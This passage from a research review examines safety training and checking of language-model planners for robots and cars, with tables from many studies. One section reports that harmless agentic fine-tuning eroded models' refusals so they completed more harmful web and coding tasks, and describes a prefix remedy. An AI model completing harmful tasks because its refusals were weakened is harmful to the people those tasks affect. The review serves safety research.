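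Mistral's task success fell the most, from 75.38% to 68.84%, but this loss looks less serious when unsafe completions are counted. Before Safe-Align, 20 of Mistral's 150 completed tasks were unsafe, compared with four of 137 afterwards. It therefore completed 13 fewer tasks overall but 16 fewer unsafely. A household might well accept that tradeoff, though a hospital robot that fails to deliver something can also do harm.

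Huang, Ding and colleagues emphasise that their Llama-3-8B model beat GPT-4 by 8.55 to 15.22 points on the share of *completed* VirtualHome tasks that were safe. On SafeRisks, which they call their most comprehensive test, the same model was only 2.79 to 3.55 points ahead. They don't say whether the preference pairs left out the VirtualHome tasks used for testing.

They compared the losses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

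| Training | Safe plans on SafeRisks | Overlap with reference plans (Rouge-L) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA only | 78.64% | 54.42 |
| DPO | 81.99% | 47.18 |
| SimPO | 84.02% | 52.87 |
| Safe-Align | 86.38% | 53.07 |

DPO made the plans safer but lowered their Rouge-L score, which measures how much their wording overlaps with reference plans on a separate set of 208 tasks. The researchers interpret this drop as a loss of planning ability, but Rouge-L doesn't measure whether a plan works. A safer plan could score lower because it contains an extra precaution. However, SimPO and Safe-Align produced plans that were safer than DPO's and overlapped more with the reference plans, so precautions alone probably don't explain the drop.

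DPO may also have been run with poor settings. Huang, Ding and colleagues list a single value of $\beta$, 2.0, for their experiments. This value is in the range that Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO, but $\beta$ has a different role in DPO. Each result also comes from one training run, so Safe-Align's 2.4-point lead over SimPO is weak evidence that the extra weight helps.

### Starting from a base model

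Llama-3-8B appears to be a true base model. Its name lacks the word "Instruct", which is in the other two models' names, and Meng and colleagues list meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3-8B as a base model, separately from the "Instruct" version.

After Safe-Align, this model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct differed by only 0.34 points on SafeRisks, or about seven tasks. General instruction tuning therefore doesn't seem necessary for this training to work, though the comparison is imperfect because the models belong to different Llama releases. The base model had also learned from thousands of household plans before it was trained on preference pairs, so its result doesn't show what it had learned about hazards from predicting text alone.

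### Training for safety and speed together

Extra checks can make a plan safer but slower. In *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues trained a planner to make plans both safe and fast, using examples instead of pairs. A program translated the rules into an automaton and searched for plans that obeyed them. A simulator then timed each safe plan, and the fastest became the training example. This order puts safety first, because speed decides only between safe plans.

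They trained Llama 2 7B in this way on 37,079 examples of drone flights and 29,037 of a robot arm moving blocks. At test time they added constrained decoding, which here blocked any action from which the plan could no longer satisfy the rules. The safety rate here is the share of plans that finish the task and obey every rule:

| Method | Drone: safety | Drone: execution time | Arm: safety | Arm: execution time |
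|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding only | 77.8% | 968.0 | 81.4% | 878.5 |
| Training only | 80.8% | 541.0 | 69.6% | 816.9 |
| Both | 95.2% | 581.9 | 93.6% | 805.2 |

With three worked examples and no constrained decoding, the untuned Llama 2 7B produced successful plans 5.2% of the time for the drone and 3.0% for the arm. Training made the plans safer and faster, but after training, about 20% of drone plans and 30% of arm plans still failed without constrained decoding.

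With constrained decoding added, the average drone flight took 7.6% longer. Wu and colleagues accept this as a tradeoff for safety, but part of the increase may come from a change in which flights are counted. The average covers only safe plans, and constrained decoding adds safe plans for tasks that the trained model would otherwise have failed. If those tasks need longer flights, the average goes up even if no individual flight gets slower. With the arm, the average time fell slightly.

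Constrained decoding also depends on a correct translation of the user's command. SELP correctly translated 98.0% of drone commands and 95.2% of arm commands. When the translation is wrong, the program enforces the wrong rule.

### Preferences in driving

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes preference pairs for driving models based on safety rules, another model's judgement, moments when a human expert took over, and the habits of individual drivers. Driving models usually choose a trajectory, the car's path over the next few seconds, instead of a written list of actions, but the loss is the same.

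*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) was designed to correct a weakness of training models to copy human drivers. If the human driver brakes hard, a trajectory that stops a metre before the driver's stopping point and one that stops a metre past it can count as equally wrong, although only the second may hit the car ahead.

Their program samples 1,024 trajectories from the model. It prefers the one with the best combination of safety score and similarity to the human driver. As the rejected partner, it picks the trajectory closest to the human one among those with a low safety score. The researchers compared this with simply rejecting the lowest-scoring trajectory:

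| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on the drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Lowest-scoring trajectory rejected | 98.4 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| Human-like but unsafe trajectory rejected | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

The more similar pairs gave better results, perhaps because the model learns little from an absurd trajectory about decisions it might get wrong. The two block plans make a good pair for the same reason. But the differences in results are small, and the same score was used to select the pairs and grade the results. In Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the car's actions affect what happens next, the trained model completed only 30.62% of routes in time and without a violation.

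Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, a project with Waymo researchers, had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the best of 12 trajectories in each scene. Pairing its choice with each of the others gave 11 pairs. They then tested the trained model against scores from human raters, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Training | Rater score |
|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 7.29 |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 |
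| Copying the trajectory that people rated highest | 7.84 |
| Copying, then pairs from human ratings | 8.01 |
| Copying, then Gemini's pairs | 8.16 |

Copying the raters' favourite trajectory accounts for about 63% of the total gain. Gemini's pairs raised the score more than pairs from human ratings, but this doesn't mean Gemini judges driving better than people do. Gemini supplied up to 11 comparisons per scene, while the raters supplied three, and the trajectories it chose scored only about 1% higher than those to which the untrained model gave the highest probability. The model trained on human pairs stayed closer to the raters' favourite trajectory, with an average error of 2.67 metres, compared with 2.88 for the model trained on Gemini's pairs.

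### What the large robot laboratories disclose

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind post-trained its Gemini Robotics-ER models on ASIMOV, a collection of questions about physical safety. On questions about scenes and about scenarios from real injury reports, these models performed about as well as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash. Post-training did help limit how much a model's answers worsened when a prompt told it to reverse its idea of desirable and undesirable behaviour. These results only cover answering questions, and the kitchen tests in *SafetyALFRED* showed that a model can name a hazard and still plan badly around it.

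A companion paper, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), puts a set of safety rules, called a constitution, into the prompt. It reports that alignment rose from 68.7% to 80.6% with one generated constitution. Rules in a prompt are easier to read and dispute than preferences spread over thousands of pairs.

### Whose preferences, and how much caution?

Training with a preference loss works the same way whether the preferences are well founded or arbitrary. In Safe-Align, the preferences come from the people who wrote the household plans, the language model that wrote the unsafe versions and the people who reviewed them. The safety prompt lists wasted water and electricity as hazards, though many people would call such waste untidy rather than dangerous. In driving, preference pairs based on one person's habits may suit that driver but not nearby cyclists,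 who had no say in them.

Even a score made of fixed rules contains someone's preferences. The overall score in DriveDPO is

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision and C for comfort. A car that never moved could get full marks for everything except progress and would then score 7/12, or about 58 out of 100. Whoever chose the weights decided how bad it is for a car to go nowhere.

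Training can make a planner too cautious if the safer plan in every pair is also the slower one, since the model may learn to prefer slower plans whether or not they are safer. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports a related problem with the rewards in an earlier method, LORD, which described only dangerous states to avoid and so gave the car too little incentive to drive. In Shang and colleagues' examples, the car brakes earlier after DPO, but average progress did not fall, so the extra caution doesn't seem to have slowed the car overall.

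Preference training can also make a model less cautious. In one example from Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, the earlier models hold back for a pedestrian who has almost finished crossing the road, while the preference-trained model drives on, as the human raters preferred. Driving on is more efficient, but the raters' scores don't measure how often such a decision would end in a collision.

All of Safe-Align's pairs set a safe plan against an unsafe one, so none of them covers a case where the more cautious plan is the worse choice. A developer who wants to avoid both unsafe and overly cautious plans could add pairs in which both plans are safe and the quicker one is preferred, or in which a useful plan is preferred to a needless refusal. SELP chooses the fastest safe plan for a similar purpose.

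## Does the training carry over to new domains and hazards?

SafeGen-LLM's models solved most of their test problems, but those problems came from the four domains they had trained on. A robot in use will meet situations that nobody put in the training data. Four things can change:

| What is new | Example for a model trained on blocks |
|---|---|
| The problem | Different blocks and goals, with the same actions and kinds of rule |
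| The wording | The same problem in ordinary language instead of PDDL |
| The domain | Loading a van, with actions the model has never seen |
| The hazard | A rule about hot blocks, when every rule in training was about order |

A model that handles one of these changes may still fail on another, so a claim that a planner "generalises" means little unless the reader knows what changed.

### What "cross-domain" means in SafeGen-LLM

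Fan and colleagues claim that their training gives "cross-domain safety generalizability". They define this as the model producing a plan that reaches the goal and obeys the domain's rules for every problem in a collection of domains. The definition doesn't require any of the domains to be new to the model. In the experiment, they were the four training domains, so the result shows that one model can learn four domains at once, but not that it can plan in a domain it wasn't trained on.

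Their abstract also claims generalisation to "novel safety properties". But the paper lists one set of rule types for each domain and doesn't mention keeping any back for the test.

The real test of transfer changed how the problems were written. Qwen3-14B, which had trained only on PDDL3 prompts, was given the same 200 problems in ordinary language and in JSON, a structured format for exchanging data between programs.

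| Input | Success rate | Problems solved | Precondition violations | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL3 | 95.5% | 191 | 8 | 1 |
| JSON | 92.5% | 185 | 8 | 5 |
| Ordinary language | 84.0% | 168 | 23 | 8 |

The model performed well with both JSON and ordinary language. Its performance dropped with each, but only the drop with ordinary language is too large to be chance. Safety violations rose with both formats, and in Blocksworld they went from none to four out of 50 with each. The numbers are small, but they suggest that how well the model follows the rules depends partly on how the prompt presents them.

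The ordinary-language prompts were converted from complete PDDL files, so they contained every fact and rule. Someone asking a robot for help would leave most of these out, so the 84% applies only to full specifications in plain words.

### Larger problems in a familiar domain

Even new problems in a trained domain can be too much if they are bigger than the ones in training. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained Gemma-2-9B, an instruction-tuned Google model, on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. One version learned from a classical planner's solutions. Another learned from random walks, which are series of legal moves chosen at random, with the final state taken as the goal. The researchers then tested both on problems with up to ten blocks. The figures are percentages, averaged over three training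 runs:

| Number of blocks | 3–5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's solutions: goal reached | 100 | 59 | 31 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Random walks: goal reached | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks: every action valid | 97 | 72 | 60 | 55 | 51 | 58 |

Adding a sixth block lowered the better model's score by about 40 points. The model trained on random walks never reached the goal of a larger problem, although more than half its plans contained only legal moves. It had apparently learned which moves are legal but not how to reach a goal with them.

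The models' internal activity shows a similar pattern. Emami and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from this activity whether a proposed action was valid, and the classifiers still worked well on the larger problems. The activity therefore contained information about which actions were valid, but the models still wrote plans that failed.

The results also varied widely between training runs. For the model trained on the planner's solutions, the standard deviation across the three runs was 27 points with six blocks, although the runs differed by only about one point on familiar sizes. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about generalisation.

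### Zero out of 500 in two new domains

The clearest test of whether training carries over to new domains is *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, by Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on problems from ten domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, Ferry and Spanner. Going by Qwen's naming convention, this small model had already been post-trained. A classical planner solved the problems and VAL checked the solutions, which gave 4,000 examples per domain. The researchers used 80% of the 40,000 examples for training and the rest for validation.

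After three passes through the training data, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same domains. It solved all the problems in Spanner and Floor-tile, but 56% in Parking and only 16% in Satellite.

The researchers then gave the model 250 problems from each of two domains it hadn't seen, Rover and Briefcase. It solved none of the 500, which is compatible with a true success rate of at most about 0.7% on similar problems.

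The failed plans, unlike those of untuned models, had correct syntax, used the new actions with the right kinds of object, and broke preconditions relatively rarely. But they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. So the notation and a fair grasp of when an action is possible did carry over from training. But the model, much like the Gemma model that had learned from random walks, lacked a way to choose actions that lead to an unfamiliar goal.

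This kind of failure could be a problem for a robot. A robot stops if its plan fails at the first step, but it can carry out an aimless plan and would keep moving things around for no purpose. Belcamino and colleagues did not include safety rules, so nobody knows how many of these plans would also have been dangerous.

### Three changes that didn't help

To find out what the model had learned, the researchers trained three more versions.

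A program replaced every name with an arbitrary symbol, such as a_0 for an action or o_7 for an object. The symbols were consistent within a problem but changed between problems, which kept the model from learning that a_0 means "drive". The share of problems scrambled this way rose gradually from none to all during training.

The compact notation left out each plan's step numbers, brackets and the word that marks its end. The actions stayed the same, and a program restored the full notation before VAL checked the plan.

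*Validator reward.* This version started from a model that had trained on compact notation for one pass and solved 51.9% of the familiar problems. It then trained with GRPO, in groups of three plans. A successful plan earned 1, a plan that ran but missed the goal 0.1, a plan with a broken precondition −0.1, and an unreadable plan 0. (Under this scheme, an unreadable plan scores higher than one that fails on a precondition.)

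| Version | Ten trained domains | Two new domains | Largest changes from the standard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 0% | – |
| Scrambled names | 71.4% | 0% | Maintenance from 98% to 0% |
| Compact notation | 72.2% | 0% | Blocksworld from 90% to 4%, Floor-tile from 100% to 73% |
| Validator reward | 78.1% | 0% | Parking from 56% to 14%, Floor-tile from 100% to 80%, Satellite from 16% to 34% |

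Belcamino and colleagues conclude from the first two changes that the model depends heavily on surface form, but the results for individual domains support this only weakly. With scrambled names, the model solved 115 fewer problems out of 1,000, and 98 of those were in Maintenance. Its average in the other nine domains fell only from 81.2% to 79.3%. With compact notation, the entire loss came from Blocksworld and Floor-tile, and the average for the other eight domains rose slightly.

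The Blocksworld collapse may not be due to the notation. The standard version scored 96% in Blocksworld after one pass through the data, 50% after two and 90% after three. With swings of that size and only one run per version, a single bad score is hard to interpret. Names also have different effects in different set-ups. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025), language models prompted to write a program that solves every problem in a domain sometimes did better when all the names were meaningless.

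None of the changes helped in Rover and Briefcase, which isn't surprising. Scrambling the names stops a model from relying on words, but the model is still trained on only ten sets of actions, and it can learn a routine for each from how the actions fit together. Compact notation changes only how a plan looks. The validator rewards any method that works in the training domains, even if it works nowhere else.

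### How much does the zero prove?

The result is strong evidence that this model, trained this way, could not plan in new domains. It is much weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general, as the researchers acknowledge, because they tested one small model, once per version, on two domains.

There are other reasons for caution. The paper gives no score for the untuned model on Rover and Briefcase, so the training may have left its ability there unchanged or reduced it. The new problems may also have been hard regardless of training for a model of this size, which solved only 16% of problems in Satellite after thousands of examples. The model also had only one attempt at each problem, at a setting that almost always picks the most likely next word. Language models tend to repeat themselves at such settings, which may have contributed to the loops. Using VAL to check several hundred attempts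 per problem would show whether correct plans were just rare.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of its planning tasks even when the names were scrambled, which shows that the zero is not a limit on language models in general. Gemini has no documented training for planning, so its ability must have carried over from something else.

### Does broader training help?

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied which training tasks help a model in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning in one of four simulated environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were an online shop, Sokoban, a household (ALFWorld) and a science laboratory (SciWorld). In early experiments, scores rose in the training environment but fell in the others.

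Realism mattered less than other properties of the training environment. Training on Sokoban, a plain grid puzzle, prepared the model better for SciWorld than training on ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld involve similar handling of objects. Liu and colleagues think two properties explain this: how much information the model has to read at each step, and how hard it is to plan ahead. Sokoban ranks highest on both. But with only four environments, many other differences between them could explain the pattern just as well.

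Liu and colleagues tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant details to what the model read during training. This consistently improved its results in other environments, but they measured only whether the model completed its tasks. The same method would be worth testing for safety, since Zhang and colleagues found that two irrelevant actions were enough to make plans less safe.

Two of their other findings are relevant to planners like SafeGen-LLM. Supervised training before reinforcement learning protected the model's skills in the domains that the supervised training covered but weakened them in other domains. Step-by-step reasoning did not always raise the model's scores in the training environment, but it helped considerably to preserve performance elsewhere. Fan and colleagues and Belcamino and colleagues both began with supervised training and taught their models to write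 plans without reasoning. Those choices may work well for familiar problems but hurt performance on unfamiliar ones.

A developer can also avoid the difficulty by training the model to describe problems and leaving the search to a classical planner, which works in any domain that has a correct description. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* trained Qwen2.5-7B this way. The trained model solved 48% of trip-planning problems and 40% of calendar problems, though neither kind of task was in its training. GPT-4o, which had no such training, solved 16% and 12% when it wrote descriptions for a planner. The gap may reflect differences between the models as well as transfer from training, because the paper doesn't give Qwen2.5-7B's scores before training. When GPT-4o reasoned through the calendar problems itself, it solved 34%, which is within the margin of error of the trained model's score.

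A planner can still find a plan when the model's description leaves out a safety rule or some other part of the task. On the planning benchmark used for training, 70.8% of the model's descriptions led to a plan, but only 66.3% led to a plan for the problem as stated, so about one plan in 16 solved a different problem.

Ten domains may be too few. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) describes a program that generates an almost unlimited supply of planning, logic and other formal problems for reinforcement learning. Its initial tests measured how hard the problems are for frontier models, but they did not measure whether training on them carries over. The direct experiment would be to train models of several sizes on 10, 50 or 200 domains, with several runs each, and test them all on the same new domains.

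### New hazards

There is even less evidence about new hazards. The closest thing to a test comes from Xu and colleagues, who trained a model on plans without safety rules and then gave it rules in the prompt. Of its plans that reached the goal, 80% broke the rules. The test made violations likely, but learning to plan in a domain evidently did not teach the model to obey rules that first appeared in the prompt.

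DESPITE can also serve as a test of transfer, because none of the models in it has documented training in safe planning for robots. Any caution they showed probably came from general training, which worked far better for some models than for others.

Training can hardly cover every danger in advance, so another approach is to keep the safety rules outside the planner, where people can add to them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, describe a system for robots that handle objects on a table. It stores its rules as sentences, and for each task a small network selects the ones that apply. The network turns each rule into a point $x$ and turns the task and scene together into a dividing plane with direction $w$ and offset $b$. A rule applies if

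$$\frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert} > 0$$

This lets the system learn that a rule about liquids matters when a laptop is on the table but not when the table is empty. Matching rules by similar wording alone would miss that distinction.

The planner, a model that also works from images, uses the selected rules to write a plan. A second such model, the inspector, checks it. If the inspector finds a danger, it corrects the list of rules, adding new ones where necessary, and the planner tries again. After three failed inspections, the robot calls a person. If a reviewing program approves a correction, the system stores the new rules and uses the correction to retrain the selector and the inspector.

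The planner can therefore receive a rule about a new hazard without retraining. But the inspector has to detect the hazard first, and it is a model with gaps in its own knowledge. If neither it nor the planner identifies the danger of a knife near a child, the plan passes and no new rule is stored. A mistaken correction that gets past the reviewer would also affect later tasks.

### Can planning training undo earlier safety training?

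Developers usually train instruction-tuned models to refuse harmful requests. Further training on harmless tasks can weaken this. The most informative study here is Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They trained models as *agents*, meaning models that act through tools such as a web browser or program code, and all the training examples were harmless. They then gave the models 165 ordinary web tasks and 63 harmful ones. These counts follow from the published percentages:

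| Model | Agent training | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused | Harmful tasks attempted without success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | 4 | 15 | 20 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | After | 37 | 39 | 5 | 19 |
| GLM-4-9B | Before | 9 | 17 | 2 | 44 |
| GLM-4-9B | After | 28 | 34 | 3 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before | 5 | 9 | 2 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | After | 12 | 36 | 8 | 19 |

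All three models completed far more harmful tasks after training. For Llama, the share rose from 23.8% to 61.9%, while its refusals fell from 31.7% to 7.9%. (Another table in the paper gives 76.2% and no refusals for what appears to be the same trained model, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

Hahm and colleagues attribute the change to weaker safety training, but the table suggests that greater skill also contributed. Before training, GLM and Qwen refused hardly any harmful web tasks but mostly lacked the skill to finish them. After training, they refused slightly more, so the added harm on the web came from greater skill. Llama refused fewer tasks after training and also became more skilled.

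After training, every model tested refused fewer harmful coding tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate fell from 19.9% to 3.2%, and the share of these tasks it carried out rose from 50.2% to 77.8%. The same training raised its success rate on simulated household tasks from 50.8% to 83.9%, so a developer of household planners would face a similar trade-off between completing more tasks and refusing fewer harmful ones.

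Their remedy, called PING, adds a short text to the start of the model's answer. Starting every answer with "I can't" made the trained Llama model refuse all the harmful web tasks, but cut its success on ordinary web tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%. So the researchers had GPT-4o propose 100 other openings over 20 rounds and kept the one with the highest sum of refusals and completed tasks. On average, refusals rose by 68.3 percentage points on the web and 44.6 in coding, while success on ordinary tasks fell by 1.8. The effect was uneven, and Llama still refused only 35.6% of the harmful coding tasks.

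Ordinary tests can miss this kind of damage. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer harmless questions using a search engine. The models' refusal rates hardly changed, but when a model had to search before it could refuse, its searches were much less safe than before the training. Adding a training penalty for searches whose internal representations resembled those of harmful searches restored the earlier level of safety without reducing accuracy. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) likewise found that all its fine-tuned agents, including those trained on harmless data, did worse on tests of truthfulness and toxic language, while their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not fall.

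Fan and colleagues report no such check on SafeGen-LLM, but its training gives reason to want one. Every training answer is a plan, the prompt forbids anything else, and GRPO gives prose, including any refusal, the lowest reward, −1. If someone asked the trained model for a harmful plan, its training would favour writing one. Refusing wouldn't help with the knife and the child, where the request is harmless and the robot needs a safer plan, but a planner should be able both to refuse harmful requests and to find safer plans for harmless ones. A developer could add harmful and impossible requests to the training problems and reward the model for refusing them.

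## What must be shown before a trained planner is deployed?

After both stages of training, Qwen3-14B broke no safety rules in 50 problems each from Blocksworld, Ferry and Spanner. That is a good result, but a planner that breaks a rule in one plan out of 20 would still have about an 8% chance of getting through 50 problems without a violation. Before deploying a planner, a developer needs to know how often the whole robot would do harm where people will use it.

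### What a clean test proves

Suppose a planner breaks a rule with probability $p$ in each plan, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through $n$ trials without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. A clean test rules out, at 95% confidence, every rate for which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large.

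| Trials without a violation | Highest violation rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The more common two-sided interval would put the limit for 50 trials at 7.1%. The Blocksworld result is also slightly weaker than it looks, because six of the 50 plans stopped at a broken precondition and only 44 ran to the end. For 44 clean trials, the one-sided limit is 6.6%.

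A robot that carries out 20 plans a day would break a rule more than once a day at a violation rate of 5.8%. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would break a rule about every seven weeks, and a fleet of 1,000 such robots would together do so 20 times a day.

Showing that a planner's violation rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a violation, or about 4,750 trials with one. A planner with a true rate of one in 2,000 is twice as safe as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a violation. A developer may therefore be tempted to adjust the planner and retest it until it passes, which makes a false pass more likely. A planner whose true rate is exactly one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a single 3,000-trial test and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The number of trials and repeats should therefore be fixed in advance.

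All this assumes that the trials resemble real use. The planner that Belcamino and colleagues trained solved 83% of problems in familiar domains and none of 500 in new ones, so 3,000 clean trials with blocks are not evidence of how a planner will perform in a kitchen. DESPITE's tasks are deliberately hard, so its danger rates do not predict how often a planner will be dangerous in ordinary use. The trials also have to cover different settings, because 3,000 tasks completed in one kitchen do not show how a robot will perform in others.

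### Checking each plan before the robot moves

A check on every plan can stop violations from reaching the robot even if the planner still makes them. Xu, Liu and Kong (2026), in *SafePilot*, describe such a check in detail:

1. The user states the task and its rules, with the rules in ordinary language.
2. A language model translates the rules into logical formulas. Some concern a single action, such as never picking up a block while holding another. Others concern order, such as visiting city A before city B.
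3. A human expert reviews the formulas, and the model rewrites them until the expert approves. The same rules need only one review.
4. The language model writes a complete plan.
5. A solver checks the plan against the formulas.
6. If the plan fails, the program tells the model which step broke which rule, and the model writes a new plan from the beginning.

The program stops when a plan passes or after a preset number of attempts. Each attempt is a whole new plan because keeping the steps that passed could leave the robot in a position from which it can't reach the goal.

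Fan and colleagues ran SafePilot with Qwen3-14B before and after its planning training:

| Domain | Untuned: success | Untuned: attempts | Trained: success | Trained: attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 50% | 3.50 | 94% | 1.36 |
| Ferry | 0% | 5.00 | 98% | 1.12 |
| Grippers | 50% | 3.00 | 98% | 1.14 |
| Spanner | 0% | 5.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Average | 25.0% | 4.13 | 97.5% | 1.16 |

The paper calls the attempts "retries", but it describes the 1.00 in Spanner as a single pass, so the figures seem to include the first attempt.

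The trained model had solved 95.5% of the 200 problems without SafePilot, so the check added only four solved problems. Its larger benefit is that it stops faulty plans from reaching a robot, which would otherwise have tried to carry out nine of them. Five problems end with no plan when the check is used, which is usually safer.

If the attempts were independent, a planner that succeeds 95.5% of the time would almost never fail five times in a row. This planner did so on five problems, which suggests that there are a few problems it can't solve even with more attempts.

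The untuned model averaged 5.00 attempts with no success, which suggests a limit of five. If so, the 25 failures in Grippers account for so many of the total attempts that the 25 successes must all have come on the first try, so feedback can't have produced them. SafePilot's usual prompt includes a worked example that Fan and colleagues' prompt lacks, which may explain much of the rise from 2% to 50%.

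Fan and colleagues conclude that GRPO is essential for SafePilot to work well. Their trial shows that some training is essential, but they didn't test SafePilot on the model trained with SFT alone, which already solved 87% of the problems without SafePilot.

### What the check guarantees

Any plan that SafePilot releases obeys the formulas, though Xu and colleagues point out that it may not release a plan at all. As with VAL, the guarantee covers only the formal description. If a plan is dangerous in a way that the description leaves out, it passes on the first attempt, so the feedback loop never starts.

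A rule can also be wrong. SELP, which translated users' commands into rules automatically, got about 5% of its robot-arm commands wrong. The description of an action may also not match what the machine does. *Soteria* (2026), which verifies software agents' plans before they use any tool, assumes that its tool descriptions are accurate and still needs people to validate the formal rules.

The checker itself needs testing on tasks that have safety constraints. In *SafeOrchestrate* (2026), where a language model controls connected devices, most of the test tasks had no such constraints, so the only evidence that the system enforces them is one worked example.

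A second language model could look for hazards that nobody has written down. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a method of this kind that caught up to 90% of faults without false alarms. If 5% of a planner's plans were dangerous and the checker missed a tenth of those, 0.5% of all plans would be dangerous ones that the checker missed, five times the target of one in 1,000. The true figure could be higher, because the checker may miss the same dangers as the planner. The survey warns that a model that writes unsafe plans can also justify them when it reviews its own work.

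### Are verified programs safe in combination?

Checking takes much more work when a job has many parts. A robot with ten verified driving programs, such as going straight or turning left, could follow 100,000 different five-part routes. Yang and colleagues offer a theorem that is meant to make checking each route unnecessary.

The theorem applies to rules that a robot breaks at a definite moment. The record of everything up to that moment is a *bad prefix*, because nothing the robot does later can undo the violation. The theorem makes two assumptions:

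- Each program satisfies the rules when it runs alone.
- The handover between programs is harmless. If a record $h$ is not a bad prefix, adding the state $q$ in which one program stops and the state $q'$ in which the next begins does not make it one.

In symbols, the second assumption is

$$h \notin \text{Bad} \;\Rightarrow\; h\,L_1(q)\,L_2(q') \notin \text{Bad}$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ list the facts that hold in each state. If both assumptions hold, the theorem says, the combined program satisfies the rules too. The developer would then have to check ten programs and 100 handovers instead of 100,000 routes.

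The handover assumption is needed because two programs that are each safe alone can break the rule about pedestrians when one follows the other. For example, the first may end with a pedestrian in view and the second may begin by driving off.

However, the proof does not cover rules that depend on events further back, such as the limit of one visit to the tool shed. It shows that no rule is broken up to the first state of the second program, and that the second program breaks no rule by itself, but not that the two programs together break none. For rules like the shed limit, the developer would have to verify each program from every relevant history, which here means both when the worker has already entered the shed and when the worker has not.

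Yang and colleagues also ran combined plans on an outdoor robot. In the one run they show, the robot followed the rule throughout, but a single run can't reveal a gap of this kind.

### Checking again at the moment of action

A plan can depend on information that isn't available when the planner writes it. In a simulation from *Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026), a drone searches for a person, and then a wheeled robot drives to the person's position. Checking the original plan can't show whether that position will be valid, because the drone hasn't found it yet.

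The researchers therefore placed a conventional program between the planner and the robots. Before each action, it checks that the robot has the skill, that the step comes at the right time and that any position the step needs has arrived. They compared GPT-5.4 mini's performance as the planner with and without this check, using the same prompt. Eight of the 20 scenarios contained a deliberate fault, such as an unavailable robot or a corrupted position.

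Without the check, 23% of the steps sent to the robots were faulty. All eight deliberate faults got through, and six made a robot move. In one of those cases, the robot kept driving towards a forbidden destination until time ran out. With the check, no faulty step got through (95% interval 0% to 8%). The check also blocked all eight deliberate faults, but eight is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the share it would block goes as low as 68%.

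The planner had the rules in its prompt in both conditions, so giving it the rules was not enough. More information also made some errors harder to notice. In a second set of tests, a user asked for a cube to be carried to a rooftop helipad, which was not a known location. A planner with no list of skills invented an action, which is easy to detect. The planner with the full list chose a real location that the user had not asked for. A program that only checked that the location existed would have accepted this plan. The one used in the tests caught the error because it also compared the destination with the request.

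### Supplying safety knowledge while the robot works

A robot can also receive new safety information as it goes. The collision predictor of Li and colleagues does this by ranking the possible next actions again after each step. After testing it in simulation, the researchers moved it to a real arm without further training and had the arm pick objects from a cluttered table. They scored each run by adding one point for every unrelated object that had moved and two for every one that had fallen over:

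| Objects on the table | Collision score without predictor | Collision score with predictor | Successes without | Successes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The gains are large, but even ten clean runs would be compatible with a failure rate of 26%, and these runs included collisions. The planner without the predictor completed none of the tasks in the last row, so the low score of 2.1 there may be another case of a planner seeming safe only because it failed early.

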